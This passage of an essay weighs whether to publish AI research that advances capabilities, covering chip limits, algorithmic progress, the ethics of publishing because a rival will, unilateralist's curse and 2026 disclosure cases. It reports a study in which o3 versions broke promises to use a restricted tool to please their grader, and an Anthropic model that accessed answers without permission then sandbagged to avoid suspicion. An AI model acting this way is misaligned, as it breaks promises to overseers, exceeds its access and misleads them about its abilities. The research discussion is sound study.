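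*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could use these properties to restrain AI. They would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Barnett thinks this is still feasible because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few, so governments would have to act before someone trains a dangerous model. He thinks losing track of chips would be difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible.

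Scaling is also fairly predictable. When developers use more computing power, a model's error on its training task tends to fall smoothly, but Pilz and colleagues caution that its practical abilities may still appear suddenly. A regulator might therefore know how well next year's model will predict text without knowing whether it could design a weapon.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people train a model of a given quality. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everybody train a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually encounter new dangers first.

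The access effect would gradually undermine limits on chips. If a dangerous model takes 100 times as much computing power as anyone can gather unnoticed, and methods become three times as efficient each year, that margin lasts a little over four years. At ten times a year it lasts two years, and at 60 times a year just over 13 months. The published estimates that Barnett cites range from 3 to 60. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at how quickly the computing power needed to match earlier models fell between 2023 and 2025. The paper also averages the same data another way, which gives 16 times a year. At any of these rates, one published insight that makes training ten times as efficient halves the remaining time.

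The timing of publication also matters. Pilz and colleagues stress the period between a leading company's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others, because society can use that time to build defences. Suppose the leader spends 100 times as much as a smaller group and methods improve tenfold each year, so the smaller group reaches the same capability two years later. If somebody publishes a further tenfold gain before either has the capability, both reach it a year sooner and the gap stays at two years. Publishing the gain just after the leader reaches the capability shortens the gap to one year.

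A defender of the argument from the path can reply that these limits would weaken in a world of scaling too, because companies constantly improve efficiency by trial and error. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain may come from better training data. As the limits weakened, people without the insight might have only opaque models. The reply is fair about the long run, but a tenfold gain on top of the usual improvements still leaves governments less time.

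Ideas also spread less freely than the comparison with chips suggests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate the largest algorithmic advances of the past. Limiting chips might therefore slow the discovery of new methods too, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically. Publishing a result reduces the computing power others need, because they don't have to repeat all the experiments that led to it.

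Controlling chips also doesn't make the permitted models safe. An inspector who knows how many chips a company used still can't tell whether its model is deceptive. Chip limits can give people more time to make models safe, and interpretability can help them do it. Amodei hoped for this combination when he argued that limits on chip exports could give interpretability researchers one or two more years. Someone who wants both has good reason to publish tools for inspecting models, and to be careful with anything that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train them.

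### Christiano's forecast about agents

In 2023, Christiano argued that, at a given level of capability, people would be safer relying on language model agents than on larger language models. The agents he had in mind divide a task into steps that people can read and judge, and they could reach the same capability with a weaker model inside them. He thought this reduced the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. He believed that danger grows with the complexity of whatever developers train end to end, which means rewarding the final result and letting the system work out how to reach it.

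He also thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In the comments, he guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, and that the advantage of writing out reasoning and using tools would keep growing.

Habryka disagreed. He pointed out that Auto-GPT, a well-known early agent, didn't really work, and he knew of almost no task where splitting the work into subtasks worked better than a good prompt. Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well and did worse without some of its components. Habryka accepted the example but still expected companies to get better agents mainly through end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments. He thought those agents would be hard to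 inspect and align, and he predicted that models' written accounts of their reasoning would become less faithful to what they were doing.

OpenAI announced o1 a little more than a year later. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that reinforcement learning had greatly improved models at mathematics, programming contests and similar reasoning tasks, and that companies were rushing to increase spending on it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Christiano was right that written reasoning would become more valuable, but he underestimated end-to-end training. Habryka's forecast of how companies would improve their models was much more accurate.

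*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied one possible consequence of extensive reinforcement learning, which is that a model may try to please its grader, the program or model that scores its answers, instead of doing what people want. These two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped.

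*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the results of a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. An early version of the model broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from late in the training run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

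These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The trend also varied between tests. Still, the experiment is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the kind of problem that Christiano had hoped agents would avoid. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic model that accessed the right answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

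The readable steps are still somewhat useful. In the promise test, the model often wrote that it was choosing what the grader wanted. But Højmark and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't clearly match its final action. So a person could read every step and still not know why the model acted as it did.

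None of this refutes Christiano's claim that agents built from readable steps are safer at the same level of capability. Companies didn't test that claim fairly, because they trained their best agents differently. Christiano was willing to use reinforcement learning if the reward came from an overseer's opinion of each step, regardless of what the step led to. Companies instead relied heavily on rewarding final answers that a program could check. They kept the written reasoning, which was useful, but changed the training that was supposed to keep it trustworthy. Hobbhahn and Chan had expected much the same to happen to readable network designs. This is only one case, and agents may be unusually easy to modify, but it is a reason to ask what would stop companies from doing the same to the next readable design.

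### When the argument holds

A method for detecting deception has a better chance of meeting the following conditions than a discovery that mainly saves computing power. The argument from the path is a good reason to publish a capability advance if:

- people can use the discovery to inspect or correct finished models at the new level of capability, as well as the components it explains;
- developers have a reason to keep the models readable when they modify the design, or toolmakers can keep up with the changes;
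- models with a given capability are easier to inspect than they would have been without the discovery, even if companies spend the whole efficiency gain on larger ones;
- the benefits for safety come no later than the gain in capability, and don't depend on a further breakthrough;
- the discovery saves safety researchers more time than it takes from them by bringing powerful AI closer, with enough left over to make up for what everyone else loses;
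- any damage to limits on computing power that governments have, or may soon want, is smaller than the gain from better inspection.

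## Is "someone else will publish it" a good reason?

Suppose two laboratories independently find the same way to make training much cheaper. Both think it would be better if nobody published it, but each publishes because it is sure the other will publish next month. Both predictions are correct, but if both laboratories had kept quiet, the method might have stayed private for years.

Whether either laboratory has a good excuse depends on the fourth premise of the argument from rediscovery, that a researcher should judge a decision to publish by the difference it makes. Better evidence about rediscovery wouldn't settle the question, because each laboratory was right about the other.

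Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Once the method is public, it does 10 units of harm, and a second paper about it adds no further harm. Each paper also contains safety experiments of its own, worth 1 unit of benefit. The table shows the total effect on the world.

| | Laboratory B withholds | Laboratory B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A withholds | 0 | −9 |
| Laboratory A publishes | −9 | −8 |

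If B is certain to publish, A does slightly better by publishing too, and the same is true of B. So they end up at −8 when they could have had 0, even though neither is selfish or mistaken about the facts.

### When one more paper makes no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better not to develop them, but points out, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Most people wouldn't be impressed by the same excuse from a hired killer, but Glover thought consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, would find it very hard to refute.

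Glover first separated this excuse from a similar one, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The same applies to small capability advances. If each of 100 papers brings dangerous AI nine hours closer, nobody will notice the effect of any one paper, but together they bring it more than a month closer.

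This doesn't mean the two laboratories are wrong to publish, because a second paper about the same method adds no harm once the first is out.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't settle the matter either. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, argued that the answer depends on how fully one describes the act. It would be terrible if every laboratory published dangerous methods, but if each published only those that another was certain to publish anyway, no single decision would add to the harm. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description gives a stricter answer, but following it can be disastrous. A country might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had disarmed.

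Derek Parfit changed his mind about this problem. He imagined two men who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. By that reasoning, both laboratories would be acting wrongly. But in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the argument and returned to judging each act by its expected effects. He warned that "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do". On this view, each laboratory may do the best it can, given what the other does, while the two together do worse than they could. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, just as there is none in people being weak individually but strong together.

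Under his later view, the laboratories still bear much responsibility. The draft includes a version of the shooting in which each man fires only because he thinks the other is about to. If they had agreed on this beforehand, each made the other more likely to shoot, and each acted wrongly then. A laboratory that tells everyone it will publish regardless of what its rivals do is in a similar position, because it helps create the certainty that it later uses as an excuse.

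Before publishing, a laboratory also needs to be much more certain that its rival will publish than it might think. With the numbers in the table, A gains 9 by withholding if B also withholds and loses 1 if B publishes, so withholding is better on average whenever B has more than a 10 percent chance of withholding. A laboratory that is 85 percent sure that its rival will publish should therefore still withhold, even if it feels that its decision makes no difference. If the papers contained no safety experiments, A would lose nothing by withholding, and even a tiny chance that B would also withhold would be reason enough to do it.

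Glover's own answer to the weapons scientist was that acts which seem to make no difference often do, through side effects. If the scientist refuses the job on principle, colleagues may come to see such work as less respectable, whereas an applicant who merely fails to get it will complain about the shortage of jobs. Someone who takes the job can still campaign against weapons research, but will look like a hypocrite. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, in what Glover called a spiral, much as people who sell a currency make others lose confidence in it. Usually no one can say how many people it takes to start one.

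Glover admitted that these effects won't always be large enough. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Withholding research is also a weak example to others because it is normally invisible. If nobody knows that a laboratory had a dangerous result, its decision to keep quiet can't inspire anyone.

### Taking the place of a worse rival

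Sometimes the person making the excuse expects to do some good. Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George has poor health and small children, and his wife's job strains the family. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the work more eagerly.

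A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness and suffering they lead to, will tell George to accept. Williams doubted that this was right, because he thought people are specially responsible for what they do themselves and utilitarianism leaves this out. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises his objection as a complaint that the theory makes us responsible for what other people do.

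A careful AI laboratory might reason as George is supposed to. It expects a careless rival to release a dangerous method as a ready-made program, so it publishes first, giving only the general idea and a warning. But George would keep the other chemist out by taking the job, because there is only one vacancy. Publishing first doesn't stop the rival from releasing its program a month later, and the paper might help the rival finish it. The comparison works only if the rival gives up, or releases less, because someone else has already taken the credit. A laboratory that relies on this argument should have some reason to expect that.

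Williams was also suspicious of adding distant side effects to reach the respectable answer. He thought George's choice was too private to set a precedent, and that other chemists had probably already made up their minds. This objection is weaker for a well-known AI laboratory, whose papers thousands of people read. Williams accepted that a precedent can influence even people who wrongly believe their situation is the same. If one laboratory publishes because a rival really is a week behind, others may follow its example when they only imagine that a rival is close.

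### A rule for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore any paper they expect from a colleague when deciding whether to publish, and to choose as if they were choosing for everyone in the field. They also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to what others have already published. For the same reason, they recommend judging a whole line of research instead of one paper. For example, when OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model, some critics said that its text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda, but later research began to fix that.

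The rule covers only publication by other researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe still count the chance that people who would misuse the knowledge will discover it themselves or get it from each other. A researcher can therefore argue that a hostile government already has the method, but not that another university is about to publish it.

The rule can favour publishing as well as secrecy. With B = 1, H = 2 and c = 0.5 in the earlier formula, the value of publishing is the delay for safety researchers minus the delay for companies. If a colleague will publish in three months, both delays are three months and the value is zero. Suppose instead that the researcher leaves the colleague out, and that without any publication safety researchers would need one year to get the result and companies three. The value is then −2, so the researcher should withhold. If safety researchers would need three years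 and companies one, the value is +2, and everyone in the field should publish. The researcher has to leave colleagues out when counting the benefits as well as the harms. Otherwise, they could attribute to the paper everything that companies do with it while assuming that safety researchers would soon have had the result anyway.

The rule works well for the two laboratories in the table. They are in the same position and reason in the same way, so if both follow it they get 0 instead of −8. The rule works badly if B will publish regardless of what A does. If A then holds back, it gets −9 instead of −8, and the only effect is that the world loses A's safety experiments.

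The rule becomes less reliable as more laboratories have the method, because only one needs to release it. Suppose ten have it, and nine of them each independently have a 90 percent chance of withholding it. The chance that all nine withhold it is then 39 percent. This falls to 13 percent if each has an 80 percent chance of withholding it, and to 4 percent if each has a 70 percent chance. Given the harms and benefits in the table, the tenth laboratory should withhold the method in the first two cases but not in the third.

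A thought experiment in Parfit's draft counts against the reply that a rival's decision, however predictable, is the rival's responsibility. A torturer's nephew visits on a holiday and may press a button that makes many victims' pain very slightly worse. The machines are already half primed, either because other torturers have pressed their buttons or because lightning has caused a short circuit. Parfit saw no moral difference between the two cases, since the nephew's act has the same effect on the victims in both. Similarly, if a researcher cannot influence a rival, it is hard to see why the rival's paper should count less than a storm that would make the result public.

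The best reason for leaving out colleagues is therefore that a shared norm can change what they do. Such a norm can influence academics who review each other's papers and move between the same few groups, but not a company that has rejected every request for restraint, even if it publishes at the same conferences. AI companies are difficult to classify because the same company may be a colleague in its safety research and a careless user of capability advances. If a company would keep the method private and build it into a product, that is independent discovery, which Shevlane and Dafoe would count. If it would publish the method, their rule of leaving out colleagues applies, but the rule makes sense only if there is some chance of persuading the company not to publish.

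### Ten groups with the same result

Even groups that care only about the common good, and that follow no excuse about their rivals, will publish too much if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose N groups have a result that they should all withhold, and each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that it should publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

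1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten groups and p = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. One group alone would make the mistake only 10 percent of the time, and twenty would make it 88 percent of the time. The groups needn't be biased towards publishing for this to happen. Their average judgement may be very good, but the most optimistic group decides for everyone. (If they all rely on the same mistaken argument, their errors aren't independent, and the chance is nearer to 10 percent.)

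Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy itself was dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether this was a mistake, but it shows that the restraint of four governments wasn't enough to keep the secret once a fifth group disagreed.

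The curse also makes it more likely that someone else will publish. A group that has correctly decided to withhold faces a 61 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish by mistake. If it publishes for that reason, and the others do the same, the chance of publication rises from 65 percent to 100 percent. With the harms and benefits in the table, the group would need to be more than 90 percent sure that someone else will publish to justify publishing, so 61 percent isn't nearly enough.

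The most obvious remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, and explaining a dangerous result to nine other groups is already a kind of publication. Discussion also won't resolve every disagreement.

A group can instead correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if all the others withhold, so it should estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that everyone else who has the result thinks publishing is a bad idea. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true value of an action and the error in each estimate both typically vary by one unit. A single group should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Few researchers could do this calculation for a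 real paper, but any researcher can require stronger reasons to publish when more groups are likely to have the result.

The third remedy is to defer to a group decision, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Researchers who still favour publishing agree to withhold if most of the others want to. In the example with ten groups, the chance that six or more independently make the same mistake is about one in 7,000. If they can't hold a vote, each can try to predict how one would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on safety guidelines.

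It is less clear who should vote. If only groups that have the result can vote, this leaves out those who avoided the research because they thought it was dangerous. In AI, this would give the most votes to the organisations that do the most capability work. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision would affect, which seems fairer but is hardly possible when the result is secret.

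Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support deferring to the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission as evidence against their view. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that scholars in the past were often too obedient, so a tendency to act alone may have offset this, whereas modern science rewards being first.

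The reply seems right for academic AI research, where careers depend on publication. It is less convincing inside the leading companies, which already keep many of their methods private for commercial reasons. An employee there who wants to publish a safety result may face too much pressure to conform, and asking what most colleagues would want could add to that pressure.

### A prediction that is hard to check

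The argument so far assumes that the laboratories predict each other correctly. In practice, researchers often have little evidence about their rivals, and their own behaviour may have produced some of it. If A prepares to publish because it expects B to, and B hears about this, B has a new reason to hurry. A will then see B hurrying and think its prediction was right. The rumour about Anthropic's chatbot that reportedly hurried the launch of ChatGPT may have worked this way. Doubts about whether others will cooperate can have the same effect, as they did when Joliot's group refused to join Szilard's pact in 1939.

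Researchers can also correctly predict that others will make a discovery but misjudge what will follow from it. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could lead to an enormously powerful bomb. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project, although the French results had already led another physicist to warn the government. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the American project.

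Rotblat eventually had evidence about the German programme. Most researchers who publish because they expect a rival to do so never learn whether they were right, because they can't tell a rival who dropped the work after reading their paper from one who never existed. A researcher could therefore wrongly assume there was a rival for a whole career without finding out.

The predictions would be easier to check if researchers had to write them down beforehand. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends that researchers publish the results they expect from a project, including its effects on society, before they begin. It also recommends keeping a record of papers that reviewers rejected as too risky. For rediscovery, researchers could record who they think will find the result, by what date, and how confident they are. If they withhold the result,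 anyone with access to the record can later see whether the prediction came true. If they publish, the supposed rivals can still be asked what they were working on at the time, though they may exaggerate how close they were. A record of only withheld papers would also be biased, since researchers tend to withhold what they think others won't find soon.

Such a record would help because the people making the prediction often gain if others believe it. Publication brings them credit, jobs and funding, and the claim that somebody else was about to publish removes the main objection to publishing. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey thought rivals were much more likely to beat them than the records suggest, even though they had no need to justify publishing a dangerous result. Researchers can test their motives by asking whether they would still publish if a rival got all the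 credit, and whether they would accept the same excuse from a company they distrust.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of Glover's paper, describes a similar worry about consequentialism. If people believed that acts which make no difference are permissible, they would use bad arguments to excuse terrible behaviour. Glover replied that people are less easily fooled than that. He mentioned an anti-litter poster covered in scraps of paper, each bearing the claim that it would make no difference by itself. He also thought a consequentialist could consistently make some exceptions in secret, provided there weren't too many. A laboratory that wants to publish can't use this exception, because everyone will see the paper and can copy the excuse.

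Self-interest can also bias people towards withholding. Researchers may be flattered to believe that nobody else could have made their discovery, and withholding a paper keeps others from finding its mistakes. A company that keeps a result secret for safety reasons may also keep a commercial advantage.

### What it costs to ignore the rival

Refusing to make predictions doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher who ignores a rival still affects what happens to other people. In Williams's second example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers Jim, a foreign visitor, the chance to shoot one of them. If he does, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. Williams accepted that Jim might be right to shoot but denied that this was obvious. Glover thought that someone who refuses in order to stay blameless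 makes other people suffer for it. He could admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but not one who explained that his integrity was worth nineteen lives.

The choice is seldom this clear in publishing research, and the victims are harder to identify. But suppose a rival is certain to publish a cheaper training method next month, and a safety group has the same method and a test that detects when models trained with it are deceptive. If the group can't explain the test without revealing the method, withholding its paper protects people for a month at most, and may leave everyone who uses those models without the test for years. The group may say it isn't responsible for what its rival does, but that doesn't help the people a deceptive model harms in the meantime.

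So how sure a researcher needs to be depends on what the paper adds. If each paper in the table contained safety work worth 5 units instead of 1, a laboratory would only need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would publish, instead of more than 90 percent. The rival's paper has to lack that safety work, and the researcher has to avoid exaggerating its value.

A laboratory that knows its rival well enough to be this confident can often ask the rival to wait. In the original example, both laboratories wanted the method to stay private, and each published only because it expected the other to publish. They could have learned this by talking to each other.

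## What options lie between publication and secrecy?

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide decisions about releasing research into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Two laboratories that agree to keep a method private still have to make all three choices. AI researchers already make such choices for practical and commercial reasons. Few of them publish all the models, data and code needed to repeat their work, and they promote some papers much harder than others.

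A partial release can be better than both full publication and secrecy if it gives safety researchers most of the head start they would get from full publication, but gives AI companies little of theirs.

### Choosing the readers

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend differential publishing, which means choosing the audience, timing and detail of a release by how much it helps safety compared with capabilities. They list four ways to publish, from the smallest readership to the largest:

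1. a private document for a small circle of people who will keep it confidential;
2. a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment;
3. a paper on arXiv, the free online archive, which academics take more seriously than a blog post;
4. a paper at a major conference, which has the widest and most mixed readership.

The biggest change for capabilities comes between sharing a private document and posting on a forum. A private document gives its readers the result at once and gives companies nothing unless somebody leaks it. Anyone can read a forum post, so choosing a forum over a conference may delay when companies notice the result, but it doesn't stop them from using it, and even the delay is unreliable. Hobbhahn and Chan mention that Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising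 its training examples, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

They also rank results by risk. Foundational insights are the most dangerous, because they can change how developers design or train models. Methods for detecting a concept inside a model seem safer, and finding one more circuit carries very little risk. They think a solution to superposition would be less likely to advance capabilities if it were a technique for listing the features of a finished model than if it were an insight into transformers that let people decode features everywhere in the network.

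Another reason to hold something back is that if researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests. The models could still deceive people in ways that nobody thought to test, so Hobbhahn and Chan want to keep some tests in reserve.

### Waiting, or announcing without explaining

Suppose that without publication, companies would find a result in six months and safety researchers in two years. If its discoverers publish after six months, safety researchers still get it 18 months early, and the companies gain nothing. Both groups get it six months later than they would with immediate publication, so the delay is worthwhile only if a month of earlier use by the companies does more harm than a month of earlier use by safety researchers does good. Once the companies have the result, waiting longer delays only the safety researchers.

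The discoverers won't know when a rival reaches the same result, so a publication date fixed in advance may be much too late. They can instead set a latest date and agree to publish sooner if a rival's paper or product suggests that the rival has the result.

Researchers can also announce a finding without explaining the method, which is most useful for warnings. If a team shows that models can fool a widely used safety test, companies can stop relying on the test before anyone else learns the method. Announcing an efficiency gain is much less useful, because it gives safety researchers almost nothing to work with and shows rivals which research to pursue, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did.

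### A closed network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposed a network of researchers from many organisations who would share interpretability results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought many people could contribute to interpretability in small steps, so he didn't want each laboratory to work alone. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that the network should stay closed until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He also thought it much more urgent to stop people publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

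In 2023 researchers at different organisations had hardly any established way to talk in confidence. Bushnaq wanted to set one up before researchers had a dangerous insight, because afterwards they would have the least time to do it. He suggested vetting people and having them sign confidentiality agreements, or at least making it normal for people to give their word that they would keep a secret. A commenter under Soares's post imagined shared lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that research would slow down.

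Members of such a network get a result as soon as they would if it were published, but it stays effectively secret from safety researchers outside the network. Newcomers suffer most, since they have no public work to learn from and nobody to vouch for them. Members also get less criticism, and their tools don't get the thousands of small improvements that 1a3orn expected from wide use. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restricting research can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups, unless outsiders can trust the process that decides what stays private.

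Secrets are also harder to keep in a large network. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a result each month, independently of the others. A group of 10 then has a 79 percent chance of keeping the result secret for two years, while a group of 100 has a 9 percent chance. Soares wanted the community to be large and thriving, which would make it more useful but also more likely to leak.

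### Publishing almost everything, and choosing other projects

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, told Hobbhahn and Chan that publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research was straightforwardly good. He thought its side effects were a low-priority concern, and suspected that people objected more because of moral rules than because of the likely consequences.

Nanda also wanted a large, open field, including academics who are excited about capabilities. He would consider whether a result directly helps capability researchers without helping anyone understand models. But he thought tracking indirect effects, such as what somebody might eventually build on a basic insight, was too difficult to be worthwhile. He hoped the field's culture would reward researchers for understanding models rather than raising the models' scores.

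One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post admired the work on transformer circuits, which includes induction heads, but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful because it inspired designs such as Hyena. The commenter preferred to recruit people by inviting them to workshops. Nanda replied that attracting many researchers to good interpretability work could be a huge benefit. Invitations give the organisers more control, but they tend to leave out capable people the organisers don't know of.

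Nanda and Casper agree that if research is too risky to publish, it is often better to work on something else. Casper points out that dangerous knowledge can be misused or copied even if its discoverers are careful. He wants any risky work done by people who don't stand to profit from it, which would exclude most employees of AI companies who own shares in them.

This is good advice when the danger is visible beforehand, as it would be in a project to reduce the compute that attention requires. It helps less with capability side effects, which researchers by definition weren't aiming for. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks at the start of a project, as medical researchers do, but acknowledge that this is difficult when so much AI research produces general abilities with many uses. Researchers who discover a side effect halfway through a project can still decide not to develop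 it further.

### What the leading companies publish

AI companies have become much more secretive about capabilities. In March 2023, Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish work aimed at making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. That month, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design and training data out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety.

In 2019, Google had a policy of checking research for possible abuse before releasing it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring more approvals to publish. The delay and extra approvals had a largely commercial purpose. Since open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by about three to six months, rivals may have matched much of the work in a delayed paper by the time it appears.

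The companies still publish a lot of safety research. In 2025 Anthropic released free software for tracing circuits in open-weight models, and OpenAI published its work on sparse transformers. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. In 2026 Højmark and colleagues were able to publish what they learned from versions of o3 that had no safety training.

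Releasing some research and withholding the rest looks like differential publishing, but each company decides for itself what to release, and it has commercial reasons to withhold results that embarrass it. Staff told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocks such papers and said it publishes them after giving the product's maker a chance to fix the flaws.

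### Two weeks in a closed circle

In November 2026, Anthropic briefly limited who could see new results about lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. This encryption relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and its designers hope it will withstand quantum computers. According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. It also gave drafts to the US government.

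One of the four papers described a quantum algorithm that could, in theory, attack the mathematics behind two US encryption standards faster than earlier methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same day. The group found that the attack was far from breaking the standards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the number of quantum operations needed to break them this way has at least 302 digits. But the group expected others to improve the attack, and it advised people to keep adopting quantum-resistant encryption. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, it also urged AI laboratories to work with the wider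 cryptographic community.

The two weeks gave outside experts time to check the work and prepare advice, but also allowed rumours to spread. Three days before publication, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Two days later, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's new website without explaining it. People began to fear that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks.

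Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, tried to calm people by writing that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to "random folks like me". Anthropic could probably have prevented much of the panic, without revealing the algorithm, by saying earlier that deployed systems were safe. Whittlestone and Ovadya recommended in 2019 that people coordinate what they say about a delayed release to avoid such confusion and mistrust.

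Anthropic had already used a longer delay for its attack on HAWK. The newsletter writer qtonicquantum reports in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* that Anthropic told the scheme's designers in June and published in July. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so the delay mainly gave its designers time to check the mathematics.

Restricted sharing had few drawbacks in both cases because neither result endangered a system in use. For the same reason, neither case shows how well a restricted group would keep a secret that companies or criminals could profit from.

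### A leak before the fix

The flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on most websites, were a harder test. They could let an attacker take over a server without a password. A PHP developer had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody found a way to exploit it at the time, and the developers could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる”*. AI tools helped in the search for such flaws.

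The maintainers planned to release a fix on 22 October and warned some companies privately so that they could prepare. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* describes what went wrong on the 20th and 21st:

- At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online without technical details. The maintainers moved the release forward by a day.
- About five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working.
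- Eight hours after the video, Fastly saw the first scanning tool named after the flaws. Some of the tools that followed described themselves as defensive.
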